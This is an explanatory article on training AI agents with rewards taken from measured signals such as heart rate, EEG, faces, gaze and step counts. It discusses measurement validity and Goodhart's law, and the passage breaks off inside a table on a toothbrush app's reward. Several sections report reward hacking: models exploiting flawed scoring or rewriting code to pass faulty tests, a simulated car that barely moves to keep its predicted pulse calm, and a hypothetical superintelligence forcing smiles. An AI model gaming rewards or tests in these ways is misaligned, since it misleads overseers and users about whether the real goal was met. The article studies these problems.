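# Measured Signals as Rewards for Deployed AI Agents: Measurement Problems and Gaming

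## Rewards taken from measurements

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent (any program that acts in some environment) takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high numbers become more likely and those followed by low numbers less likely. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, identify two distinguishing features of the method: the agent has to find good actions by trying them, without being shown the right answer, and the reward may come long after the action that led to it.

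Many of the method's early successes came in games such as backgammon, chess and Go, which have built-in scores. Most useful work has no such score, so someone who wants to train a health coach or a language tutor has to find a number that stands for doing the job well. One option is to have people rate what the agent proposes. Another is to wait for the agent's actions to take effect and then measure something in the world, such as the user's heart rate, an exam result, the month's profit, or whether the user kept the agent's edit. Such a measured consequence is a *grounded signal*. The *target* is what the designer or user actually wants, such as fitness, and a *proxy* is the measurable quantity that stands in for it.

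### Training rewards and written goals

A user who types "get my resting heart rate below 60" into a chatbot has stated a goal but has not set a reward. This request becomes part of the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The model acts on it using the abilities and habits it learned in earlier training, and its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, do not change. If a developer instead uses the same heart rate figure as a reward, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to strengthen whatever behaviour came before a good reading, including behaviour that nobody described or thought of, and the change carries over to every later user.

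Flawed scores can also cause harm without changing a model's weights. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, gave a language model three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint at a wrong answer, and on those questions only the wrong answer earned points. They raised the score by reinforcement learning and, separately, by having a second model repeatedly rewrite the instructions. Both methods produced models that exploited the flawed scoring. The rewritten instructions often described the trick in plain English, while the models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. Most of the rewriting runs, however, asked the second model to look for such tricks. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that scores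 can also be gamed through selection, when a system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *COBALT* (2026) documents models that rewrite their code within a single session to satisfy faulty tests. Training on a score differs from these other uses in that its effects last and are hard to inspect.

### The argument for measured consequences

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the general case for grounded signals. Sutton is a Turing Award winner, and Silver, his former doctoral student, led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind (The Decoder, *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*). Silver has since left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans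 from Google DeepMind*).

Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on human prejudgement, in which an expert scores the agent's health advice, lesson or proposed experiment without seeing its results. Suppose an agent proposes an exercise plan that works better than the usual ones but looks odd. The expert gives it a low score, and the algorithm makes the agent less likely to propose it again. Silver and Sutton argue that such ratings usually impose an "impenetrable ceiling" because the agent cannot discover strategies that its raters underrate. If the reward had come from the user's heart rate three months later, the plan could have scored well and the agent could have kept proposing it.

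The ceiling is probably higher than that phrase suggests. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, so an agent trained on ratings can outdo its raters up to the point where they can no longer tell good answers from bad. Past that point the argument holds, and the best evidence for it comes from mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working against a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The game-playing program AlphaZero likewise found strategies that were new to chess and Go players.

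Both systems could be graded without error, though, because a proof either passes verification or fails, and a game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents of this type never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. They answer that the world contains many quantities that could serve as rewards, including cost, profit, sales and income; error rates, accuracy, speed and productivity; exam results; energy consumption and climate metrics; hunger, pleasure, pain and health metrics; and visits and likes.

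They suggest some of these signals for particular jobs. A health assistant could earn reward from a combination of resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity, a language tutor from the user's exam results in Spanish, and a science agent working on global warming from observed carbon dioxide levels. For an agent looking for stronger materials, they suggest tensile strength or Young's modulus (a measure of stiffness) from a materials simulator, though this measurement is the output of a model. A person's report can also count as grounded if it describes a consequence, such as when someone who has eaten a cake, rather than an expert who has only read the recipe, says whether it was tasty.

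The essay reports no agent trained on any of these everyday signals, and having many measurements does not settle which one means success. *Echo* (2026), which deals with agents already at work for users, says that such agents gather vast amounts of experience but have no automatic way to tell whether a change they made met the true objective. Somebody still has to decide whether a fall in resting heart rate counts as a good result. Silver and Sutton would let users steer that decision through their stated goals and feedback. Either way, people choose the measure instead of judging each action, and the training algorithm then applies that choice thousands of times.

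### A fitness agent from target to update

In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, a user asks an agent to "improve my fitness", and the reward is computed from heart rate, sleep duration and steps. They don't specify how to compute it, and turning the user's request into a number requires many further decisions.

No device records fitness, which is the target, so the designer picks quantities that tend to go with it. Each quantity then needs an *operationalisation*, the exact rule for recording it. "Resting heart rate" could mean the lowest five-minute average during sleep or the typical reading while the wearer sits still in the morning, and the two rules will give different figures for the same heart. "Steps" means wrist movements that the band's software classes as steps. The software reduces the sensor's raw readings to a daily figure. The reward depends only on the record of these figures,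 which has gaps for days when the wearer left the band off.

A simple rule would compare this month's averages with last month's and add up the changes:

r = −w_H · ΔH + w_S · ΔS + w_N · ΔN

Here ΔH is the change in resting heart rate in beats per minute, ΔS the change in nightly sleep in hours, and ΔN the change in daily steps in thousands. The designer chooses the three weights *w*, and the heart rate term has a minus sign because a lower rate is better. With weights of 1, 2 and 1, a user whose heart rate falls by two beats, who sleeps half an hour longer and who walks 2,000 more steps a day gives the agent a reward of 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. A user who only walks 5,000 more steps a day gives it the same reward. The algorithm then makes the agent more likely to send the messages it sent in high-scoring months. If the agent sent ninety messages in such a month, a simple algorithm credits all ninety.

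Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories*, built the closest real counterpart at Google Research. Their score adds years to a person's age, or subtracts them, on the basis of four signals from a wearable device. For each signal they take a relative risk of disease from published studies, then compute

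change in age = (1 / 0.1) × Σ wᵢ · log(riskᵢ)

where 0.1 reflects a rise of roughly 10% in the risk of death with each year of age.

| Signal | How the score treats it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate | No penalty up to 60 beats a minute; risk 8% higher at 70 and 33% higher at 90 | 0.71 |
| Daily steps | Risk 12% lower for each extra 1,000 steps, with no further credit above 9,000 | 0.48 |
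| Sleep | No penalty from 6 to 9 hours; risk 20% higher for each hour short of that and 34% higher for each hour beyond it | 0.88 |
| Active minutes per week | Credit begins at 115 minutes and stops at 500, where risk is 32% lower | 0.70 |

The weights correct for overlap, because people who walk a lot also log active minutes, and full credit for both would count the same exertion twice. The weights also determine how much a change in one measurement counts relative to a change in another, which few users would guess. With these weights, going from five hours of sleep to six takes 1.6 years off the score, and lowering resting heart rate from 70 to 60 takes off about half a year.

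Lee and colleagues use the score for planning, not as a training reward. A model of the user's physiology simulates twelve weeks under different amounts of walking, sleep and exercise, an optimiser weighs the projected drop in age against the effort, and a language model writes up the plan. The team evaluated the plans on past data, with coaches and clinicians as reviewers, but has not yet tried them on live users. Optimising for the score sometimes led to unhelpful plans. For people who were already very active but short of sleep, the optimiser occasionally proposed even more steps. The score gives no credit for steps above 9,000, but extra steps could still improve the simulated heart rate and active minutes.

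### Validity, reliability and attribution

*Validity* is how well a measure reflects what it is meant to measure. Lee and colleagues' score correlates at 0.51 with a modified version of the American Heart Association's cardiovascular health score, but some of that agreement is built in, because both scores use the wearable's figures for sleep and active minutes. Predicting later disease is a harder test. Such predictions are usually judged by how often they assign the higher risk to whichever of two people falls ill sooner, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Age, sex and body mass index alone reached 0.649, and adding the wearable score raised that to 0.654, so the score adds a little information about health that those three miss.

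*Reliability* is how consistently a measure gives the same reading when the thing measured hasn't changed. A band that shows 62 one month and 67 the next for an unchanged heart is unreliable, and under the simple formula that five-beat difference would cancel the whole reward for a good month. A band that always reads five beats too high is reliable, and its error doesn't affect the reward because the formula uses changes. The same error would distort a score that used a fixed threshold of 60.

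The recording rule may matter as much as the device. In Lee and colleagues' data, mean resting heart rate was 55 beats a minute among 22,748 people in All of Us, a large American research programme, and 68 among 2,780 people in the WEAR-ME study. The two groups were close in age, body mass index and daily steps. The All of Us group logged more active minutes, so fitness may account for part of the gap, but thirteen beats is a large difference, and a different method of extracting the resting rate could produce it. The scoring rule applies no penalty at 55 beats a minute and a penalty of about 0.4 years at 68.

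*Attribution* is working out how much of a change in the signal the agent caused. Suppose a user's resting heart rate falls by four beats per minute in the month after the agent starts work. The agent's advice may have caused this, or the user may have recovered from the flu, started a new blood pressure drug or gone on holiday. Lee and colleagues name diet, medication, illness and stress as possible hidden causes in their data, because they observed people's habits rather than assigning them at random. A developer could estimate the average effect of the advice by sending it to a random half of users and comparing the two halves. But the simple formula calculates a reward for each user separately, and this comparison would not show how much the advice affected any one user.

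### Hacking, tampering, misreading and Goodhart's law

*Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, is raising the reward in a way that does not serve the target. For example, an agent rewarded for step count might send reminders that get a user to walk late at night on a bad knee. *Tampering* is raising the reward by interfering with the sensor, the record or the reward rule, as when an agent with access to the step log adds 3,000 steps to it. *Misreading* is learning the wrong lesson because the signal changed for a different reason than the reward assumes. Suppose an agent recommends beetroot juice in the week a user starts on beta blockers. The beta blockers lower the user's heart rate, but training rewards the recommendation, and the agent learns to recommend beetroot juice to everybody.

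Researchers define reward hacking differently. Biddulph and Carroll count a behaviour as hacking only if it raises the proxy and also lowers the true reward. Wahi describes a working system in which changing a prompt to adopt an automated judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of outputs that passed the judge's check on their reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Because nothing measurable got worse, Biddulph and Carroll's definition would exclude this case, but a broader definition that counts any rise in the proxy that doesn't serve the target would include it.

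Economists and auditors met this problem long before anyone trained an agent on measurements such as heart rate. Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's commentary on the auditing of British universities. "Target" here means the figure that managers tell people to hit, which is nearly the opposite of what a reward designer means by the word. Versions of the similar Campbell's law date from 1969, so the idea predates Goodhart's article.

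The saying does not specify how much pressure a measure can take or which measures hold up best, but reinforcement learning applies pressure for control purposes about as directly as any method can. Lee and colleagues' score gives credit for steps based on published observations that people who walk more develop diabetes less often. No agent was being trained to increase those people's step counts, and the association may not hold when one is.

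## Heart rate, brain activity and facial expression as rewards

In the fitness example, a lower resting heart rate was part of what the user wanted. Researchers have also used bodily reactions to evaluate events outside the body. A driver's pulse may show that the car took a bend too fast, and an observer's frown may show that a robot picked up the wrong object. These reactions take no effort and come within seconds, so a learning agent doesn't have to wait for a crash or a finished task before it gets any reward.

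Sensors record only light levels, voltages or pictures, so each of these systems needs a trained model to turn the recording into a number. The reward depends on how well that model works and on whether the reaction means what the designer assumes.

### Pulse as a sign of danger

*Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2019) used human pulse recordings to train a simulated car. When something startles or frightens a person, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, so each heartbeat pushes less blood into the fingertip. An optical sensor on the finger can detect this drop. In one recording, a driver's pulse began to shrink before the car hit a wall, so a reward based on the pulse could signal danger to the agent before the collision.

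Four licensed drivers, each with at least seven years' experience, steered a car through a simulated maze for about 20 minutes. The sessions produced about 102,000 video frames, each paired with the size of the driver's pulse on a scale from 0 to 1. McDuff and Kapoor trained a neural network on the first three-quarters of the frames to predict pulse size from the picture alone. On the remaining frames, its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the driver. The error for random guesses was 0.21 higher on average, but that baseline is easy to beat, since always guessing the driver's average would also do better.

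The drivers took no part in the next stage. A learning agent drove the simulated car, and for each frame from the car's camera the network computed the pulse size it would expect in a human driver. The reward was

r̂ = λ · r + (1 − λ) · r̃

where r is the task reward, such as the car's speed, and r̃ is the predicted pulse size, which is higher when the network predicts calm. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. A collision ended the run with a task reward of −10. The agent therefore earned reward for a *prediction* of human arousal, and nobody's live pulse entered the calculation. A network used in this way is a *reward model*, a trained model that predicts a signal so that training can continue without the person. It spares people from sitting through thousands of practice runs, but its mistakes become part of the reward.

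McDuff and Kapoor tested three tasks: keeping up speed, getting far from the start, and reaching a goal. On all three, the agent learned faster from a suitable mixture of the two rewards than from either alone, and a λ of 0.25 worked well. When λ was very low, the agent avoided collisions by barely moving. This was a mild case of reward hacking, because a car that stands still keeps the predicted pulse calm but makes no progress on the task. In another run on the speed task, the predicted pulse made up the whole reward in the first episode and less than 2% of it by episode 95. This agent went longer without crashing than one with a constant weight.

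When McDuff and Kapoor replaced the network's output with a formula for the distance to the nearest wall, the agent did worse, so the network had learned more than that distance. But its accuracy as a measure of stress seems to have mattered little. The main results come from a network trained only on the driver whose pulse it predicted worst, and networks trained on the other three drivers gave similar results. The agent may have needed only a rough signal that walls and tight turns are bad.

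Such a signal would be harder to get outside the maze. A smaller fingertip pulse is a sign of arousal, the body's general state of activation, which fear, excitement and exertion can all cause. Cold hands shrink the pulse too. The maze contained little besides walls and ramps, so arousal usually coincided with danger. On a real road, a driver's pulse might also react to an argument with a passenger, and training would then penalise whatever the car was doing at the time. A shifting finger or stray light can also change the optical sensor's reading when blood flow has not changed.

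Readings are also hard to compare between people. McDuff and Kapoor rescaled every recording to run from 0 to 1, even though two of the four drivers found the task very stressful and the other two found it a little stressful. A reading of 0.3 is therefore low relative to the rest of that driver's session, and it may indicate panic in one driver and mild concern in another.

### Brain responses to mistakes

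The *error-related potential*, a change in scalp voltage when a person notices a mistake, is a more specific signal. Electroencephalography (EEG) records it through electrodes in a cap. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a review (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026), reports that the voltage over the front and centre of the head dips about 80 milliseconds after an error in a simple choice task. A larger rise follows between 200 and 500 milliseconds. The response is involuntary and also occurs when people watch a robot or a program make a mistake.

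*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) used the brain's response to errors as the only reward for a robot arm learning the meaning of hand gestures. A person made a gesture for left, right or forward, and the arm moved. If it went the wrong way, the person's brain registered the error.

To train the error detector, each person first watched the arm make 360 preprogrammed movements, 40 of them wrong. Software cut the EEG into short stretches around the start of each movement, filtered out irrelevant frequencies and combined the 64 electrodes into 8 channels. A classifier then learned to label each stretch as "error" or "no error". During the real task, the arm received a reward of 1 if the classifier found no error response in either of two overlapping time windows, and 0 otherwise.

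With the real arm and seven people, the detector reached a balanced accuracy of 90%, ranging from 73% to 98% between people. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong moves the detector flagged and the share of right moves it let pass. The real arm made about five wrong moves out of 60. In a version with a simulated arm, the arm made about ten wrong moves out of 90, with significantly fewer in the second half than in the first.

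Kim, Kirchner and colleagues first trained the algorithm on another person's gestures and simulated, error-free feedback, before it learned from brain signals. They tested it without this pretraining on only one person, and learning remained stable. The study therefore gives good evidence that EEG feedback can support a partly trained robot, but much weaker evidence that it can train one from scratch.

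Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded EEG from five people as they watched a program play three simple grid games. They then tested how well a detector could use the recordings to separate the program's wrong moves from its right ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.89 on a maze, 0.83 on a game of catching falling eggs and 0.77 on a game of moving a cursor to a target. A detector trained only on the egg game scored 0.81 on the maze, so people may not need a new calibration session for every task.

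Watching an agent through all its training would be tedious, so Xu and colleagues showed each person 10 or 20 sample games beforehand. They fitted a model to the decoded reactions and used it to add an extra reward to the game's own win-or-lose reward. They reduced the weight on this extra reward during training, which limited the harm from wrongly decoded reactions. The agent learned 2.25 times as fast as it did without brain signals. With 20 sample games, the method needed reactions to about 506 moves per person, compared with about 2,070 when the system read the brain at every step.

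They also asked online workers to judge a maze program's moves by pressing keys, with 1.5 seconds per move. Excluding sessions in which they skipped most moves, the workers correctly marked 74% of right moves but only 53% of wrong ones. In EEG recordings from twelve people, the detector correctly classified 70% of right moves and 73% of wrong ones. The two groups worked under different conditions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that EEG's advantage is in catching mistakes when moves come too fast for deliberate judgement.

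### How decoding errors change the average reward

Suppose, as in Kim, Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, that a move earns 1 when the detector finds no error response and 0 when it finds one. Let *h* be the share of wrong moves that the detector flags, and *f* the share of right moves that it flags by mistake. A right move then earns 1 − f on average, and a wrong move earns 1 − h. If a share *q* of the robot's moves are right,

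average reward = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − h)

The table applies this formula to a robot that is right 90% of the time, with detection rates from the real-arm experiment.

| Detector | Wrong moves flagged (*h*) | Right moves flagged (*f*) | Right move earns | Wrong move earns | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Average of the seven people | 87% | 7% | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
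| Second participant | 50% | 4% | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

In every row a right move earns more than a wrong one, so a learner can still find the right moves given enough trials. Learning slows as the difference, h − f, falls from 1 to 0.80 and then to 0.46. The two people whose detectors missed the most errors had the arms that made the most wrong moves, six and seven out of 60, while the other five people's arms made four or five. The average reward is misleading, however, because the second participant's detector, which missed half of all errors, gives the robot a higher score than the average detector does for identical behaviour.

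Detectors are often much worse than these. Across the 13 studies in Achanccaray and colleagues' review, all done in laboratories, average accuracy ranged from 54%, in a test with two people, to 87.2%. If a detector is correct 54% of the time for both right and wrong moves, a right move earns 0.54 on average and a wrong one 0.46. To tell the two apart with the same confidence, a learner would then need about 280 times as many trials as with the average detector in the table.

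Learners may also stop improving early. The 2022 review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes a system that learned to decode intended hand movements from brain signals, using detected brain responses to errors as feedback. Over four sessions, its accuracy rose from chance towards the accuracy of its error detector, which was 68.8% for uninjured people and 64.2% for people with spinal cord injuries.

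Extra trials reduce only random decoding errors, and some errors are systematic. Xu and colleagues found that their detector caught 77% of mistakes in which the program moved to a wrong square, but 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed put. Under the simple 0-or-1 rule, wrongly staying put would earn 0.28 on average and moving to a wrong square 0.23, so training would slightly favour the mistake that is harder to detect.

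Boredom and heavy mental workload both weakened the error response in the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed. If boredom cut the share of wrong moves flagged from 87% to 50%, and false alarms stayed the same, the robot's average reward would rise from 0.85 to 0.89 even though its moves had not improved. Movement can also ruin a recording. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues had to exclude one of their nine recruits for the real arm because the person moved so much that the cap slid backwards.

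### Robots and language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent robot experiments use the detector's confidence instead of a yes-or-no label. In a master's thesis at Korea University, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. The arm earned 1 − *p*, where *p* is the estimated probability that an observer saw an error, in addition to a reward for success and a penalty for collisions. Late in training, it succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% for an arm with a detailed hand-designed reward and 0% for one without the EEG reward.

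Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, centred the signal so that an unsure detector adds nothing:

total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

With α at 0.3, the arm succeeded in 37% of attempts, compared with 22% without EEG. With α at 0.5, it succeeded in 14% but had the fewest collisions on average, much like the simulated car that avoided crashes by hardly moving. The best weight is uncertain because the results varied widely between runs. Kim's thesis, which used a slightly different formula, found that the largest weight it tried, 0.7, worked best.

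Both studies replayed EEG from an older public dataset, in which twelve people had watched a different robot, so nobody watched either arm. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how much decoding noise a learner can tolerate, but not about whether a person watching either arm for hours would keep producing a usable signal.

For language models, the clearest result comes from mouse movements and gaze. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) collected 1,336 questions from 59 online workers. As the workers read the answers, the researchers recorded their mouse movements and used webcams to track where on the screen they looked. A reward model that used only the text of an answer predicted the workers' preferences with 55% accuracy, and adding the mouse and eye data raised this to 64%. Chang and colleagues then trained eight language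 models with direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts a model towards the preferred answer in each pair. Answer quality improved nearly three times as much with the mouse and eye data as with the text-only reward model.

At 64% accuracy, more than a third of the verdicts were wrong. Part of the difficulty is that gaze shows attention, not approval. A reader may linger on a paragraph because it is useful or because it makes no sense.

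Work connecting EEG to language models is at an earlier stage. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a system for people who have difficulty speaking or moving. The system estimates from EEG how satisfied the user is with a picture and uses the estimate to guide its next attempt, without retraining the model. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) examines whether classifiers for mental workload and agreement, built for controlled laboratory tasks, also work in conversation, where their output might later serve as training feedback.

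### Facial reactions

Recording facial expressions takes only a camera, but they are harder to interpret than an error response. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had 17 people watch a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care what it did. The experimenters told them only that they were recording reactions for research, so the participants weren't trying to teach the taxi through their expressions.

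Because Cui and colleagues knew what had happened at each moment, they could train a network to predict the event from the head movements and facial muscle activity around it. They then used the network to rank passengers, roadblocks and parked cars by value from faces in recordings it had not trained on, and it did significantly better than chance. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi used their faces to update its estimate of the correct ranking and drove accordingly. It earned more than a randomly driven taxi in nine of the ten sessions. In seven sessions, it ended up favouring a ranking that led to the best driving.

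In this design, the taxi uses the observer's facial expressions as evidence of what the observer wants, rather than trying to produce as many smiles as possible. It chooses among only a few possible rankings, each of which determines which objects it should pick up or avoid. This leaves few opportunities for reward hacking, but the method needs a designer who already knows which events matter.

Before training the network, six of the researchers tried the ranking task themselves. They watched the faces alongside a version of the game that disguised which object was which. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average result of guessing, they scored 0.21 on average. Only one of the six clearly beat chance, and one scored below zero. The people whose faces they watched had money at stake and sat in a quiet room with nothing to look at but the game. A person cooking dinner near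 a household robot would give much weaker evidence, since many of their expressions would have nothing to do with the robot.

Recognising a facial expression correctly does not establish what it means. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and that people also use expressions to manage social situations, so the meaning varies with the person and the context. People may also react late or before the event. A user who knows how the system works can fake a reaction, for example by scowling at a hospital robot to make it take a different route.

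Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, measured how well facial expressions match opinions. In a pilot with seven people and 30 computer-drawn sketches, detected contentment correlated with people's ratings of the sketches at 0.58 and accounted for about a third of their variation. Detected sadness correlated with the ratings at −0.41.

They then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches and trained one network to predict the expressions a sketch would produce. A second network learned to alter the drawing program's output so that the predicted reactions became more positive. This also pushed a program to increase a measured reaction, though not through reinforcement learning. When 79 other people compared the results, they preferred the retrained program's sketches 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times. In a separate test, the new sketches also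 produced significantly more amusement and less sadness.

The signal was useful on average, but Jaques and colleagues found that many reactions were misleading. People smiled at the idea of a computer making drawings and at their own faces in the webcam window, and one person beamed at a scribble. Detected sadness tended to rise as people viewed more sketches, so a sketch late in a session could score worse than the same sketch at the start. The researchers had adjusted for each person's usual expression, but that does not correct for changes over the session. The retrained program also drew cats with larger, smiling faces. People liked these sketches more, so the change served its purpose, but drawing smiling faces may also be an easy way to make viewers smile.

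### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the tiny smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed rewards of this kind for machines far more intelligent than people. He argued that fixed laws for robots would always leave loopholes and that machines should instead learn from values. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this ability into more capable machines as their basic source of reward. The more capable machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and would treat the predictions as part of the reward.

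Hibbard warned against rewarding a machine for a single number such as average happiness, because the machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. If three people score 2, 8 and 8, the average is 6, but without the first person it is 8. He preferred the model of a mother who values each child and gives the most attention where it is most needed, but he did not turn this model into a formula.

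Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the proposal in a 2006 draft book chapter, asking whether such a machine, if it had the power, would cover the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006) objected in a mailing-list reply that this assumed a badly built recogniser. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by a picture that fools no human.

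He also pointed out that he had revised the idea in 2004. A fixed recogniser would be unsafe in a changing world, so one set of learning processes would keep updating the machine's definitions of "human" and "happiness". Agreement from those it currently recognised as human would reinforce this learning. A second set would learn how to act, using happiness as defined by the first set as its reward.

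Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Magical Categories* that labelled examples do not determine where a category ends. Suppose the training pictures show smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative ones. The rules "a smiling human" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit every label. A person rejects the molecular smiley face because it is plainly not what anyone wanted, but the examples contain no information about what people wanted. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story, which he said may not be true, about a network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks. It had actually learned to detect clouds, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days.

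In his other argument, Yudkowsky assumes for the sake of argument that Hibbard's recogniser is perfect. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so the design appears to work. Once the machine is powerful enough, it can force people's faces into permanent smiles. He thinks the 2004 revision fails in the same way, because the machine could mass-produce whatever it counts as a person agreeing that something is happiness.

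Hibbard's reply answers only the argument about categories, and later progress partly supports him on that. Current image models can easily tell a smiling person from a drawing of a smile. This is less reassuring when a powerful system searches for whatever the recogniser scores highest, because it may find things unlike any picture the recogniser has been tested on. Better recognition doesn't answer the argument about forced smiles, because a forced smile is still a smile. The sketching study has a harmless example of the same problem, in which a detector can correctly detect a smile but the sketch on the screen gets the credit when the person is smiling at their own webcam image.

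## Steps, tooth-brushing and blood glucose as rewards for health agents

Health apps are one of the few settings where agents have learned from body-worn sensors in daily life. The agent usually decides several times a day whether to send a message, and a sensor then records what the user did. The recorded behaviour is close to what the designers want to encourage, so these signals need less interpretation than a racing pulse or a smile. But the signals are noisy, the health benefits of the behaviour take months to appear, and the user can take the sensor off.

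### HeartSteps and the next half hour

HeartSteps is a phone app that works with a Fitbit wristband and suggests short walks. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, describe the agent they built for a 90-day trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, about two and a half hours apart, the agent decides whether to send a suggestion suited to the moment. It considers the user's location, recent use of the app, how much their steps at that time of day have varied over the past week, and how many suggestions they have had lately. If the sensors indicate that the user may be driving, it sends nothing. Its reward is

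reward = log(steps in the 30 minutes after the decision)

The logarithm makes proportional changes count equally, so going from 100 steps to 200 earns as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

The designers chose a short window because a suggestion to walk now should take effect right away. A short window also leaves less time for other causes, such as a trip to the shops, to add steps, and it gives the agent up to 450 rewards per person in 90 days, compared with one from a fitness test at the end. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes the same trade-off in an app that sends notifications when people arrive at grocery stores and restaurants. Its designers wanted a window long enough to catch the user's response but short enough to keep out noise. The right length is a matter of judgement, and a trial of activity messages for heart patients, *Testing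 the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, counts steps over 180 minutes, which in HeartSteps would run past the next decision.

A half-hour window cannot show whether a walk is extra or just moved from another time of day. If a suggestion gets someone to walk at lunchtime and they then skip their evening stroll, the lunchtime decision gets a high reward and the evening decision gets a low one for the skipped walk.

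The agent does not simply send suggestions when people walk most. It estimates how much a suggestion *adds* by comparing occasions when it sent one with similar occasions when it did not. A commuter who walks to the station either way produces a high reward in both cases, which gives the agent no reason to send anything. Since the estimate is uncertain, the agent keeps a range of plausible effects and acts at random in proportion to its confidence:

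probability of sending = Pr(effect of a suggestion now > η)

Liao and colleagues keep this probability between 10% and 80%, so that the agent goes on experimenting and researchers can analyse the data afterwards.

The threshold η represents the future reward lost by sending a message. If it were zero, the agent would favour sending whenever it expected any immediate gain, and users would tire of the messages. To estimate this loss, the agent tracks a "dosage" that shrinks by 5% at each decision time and rises by 1 if the user has received a suggestion since the previous decision time. A suggestion's contribution therefore halves in a little under three days. Every night the agent estimates how much future reward it would lose by raising the dosage further, and the next day it favours sending a suggestion only if the expected immediate gain exceeds that loss.

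The evidence for this term came from an earlier HeartSteps study, in which 37 sedentary adults received suggestions at random for 42 days. The effect on steps weakened the longer people took part and was smaller after a run of recent suggestions. In simulations built from that study, the new agent earned more total reward for 29 of the 37 people than a standard algorithm based only on immediate reward.

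There is less evidence from real users. In the pilot, eight people averaged about 288 steps in the half hour after each decision time during a first week without the app, and about 413 once they were using it. Seven of the eight took more steps with the app. But the pilot had no control group, and the app also offered weekly planning and prompts to stand up, so the agent's decisions may not have caused the extra 125 steps.

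Two of the eight show how slowly the agent adjusted. One person walked less after the first week, and the estimated effect of suggestions on them fell below zero, but the agent still sent suggestions with a probability of 20% to 40%. Another responded strongly until about 10 July, but the agent only began sending fewer suggestions around 16 July. Liao and colleagues concluded that the delayed-effect term needed improvement. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), the users, technology and content have differed across four HeartSteps deployments, so what an agent learned in one may not hold in the next.

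### The Oralytics reward, term by term

Oralytics uses a Bluetooth toothbrush and a phone app to encourage better brushing. Susan Murphy, a statistician who also worked on HeartSteps, is one of its designers. Twice a day, the agent decides whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on the user's brushing or a motivational message. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, set out the reward, and *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives the same form for the deployed agent:

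R = Q − C

Q = min(B − P, 180)

C = ξ₁ · [B̄ > b and Ā > a₁] + ξ₂ · [Ā > a₂] if the agent sends a prompt, and 0 if it does not

Each square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

| Term | Meaning | What it is there to prevent |
|---|---|---|
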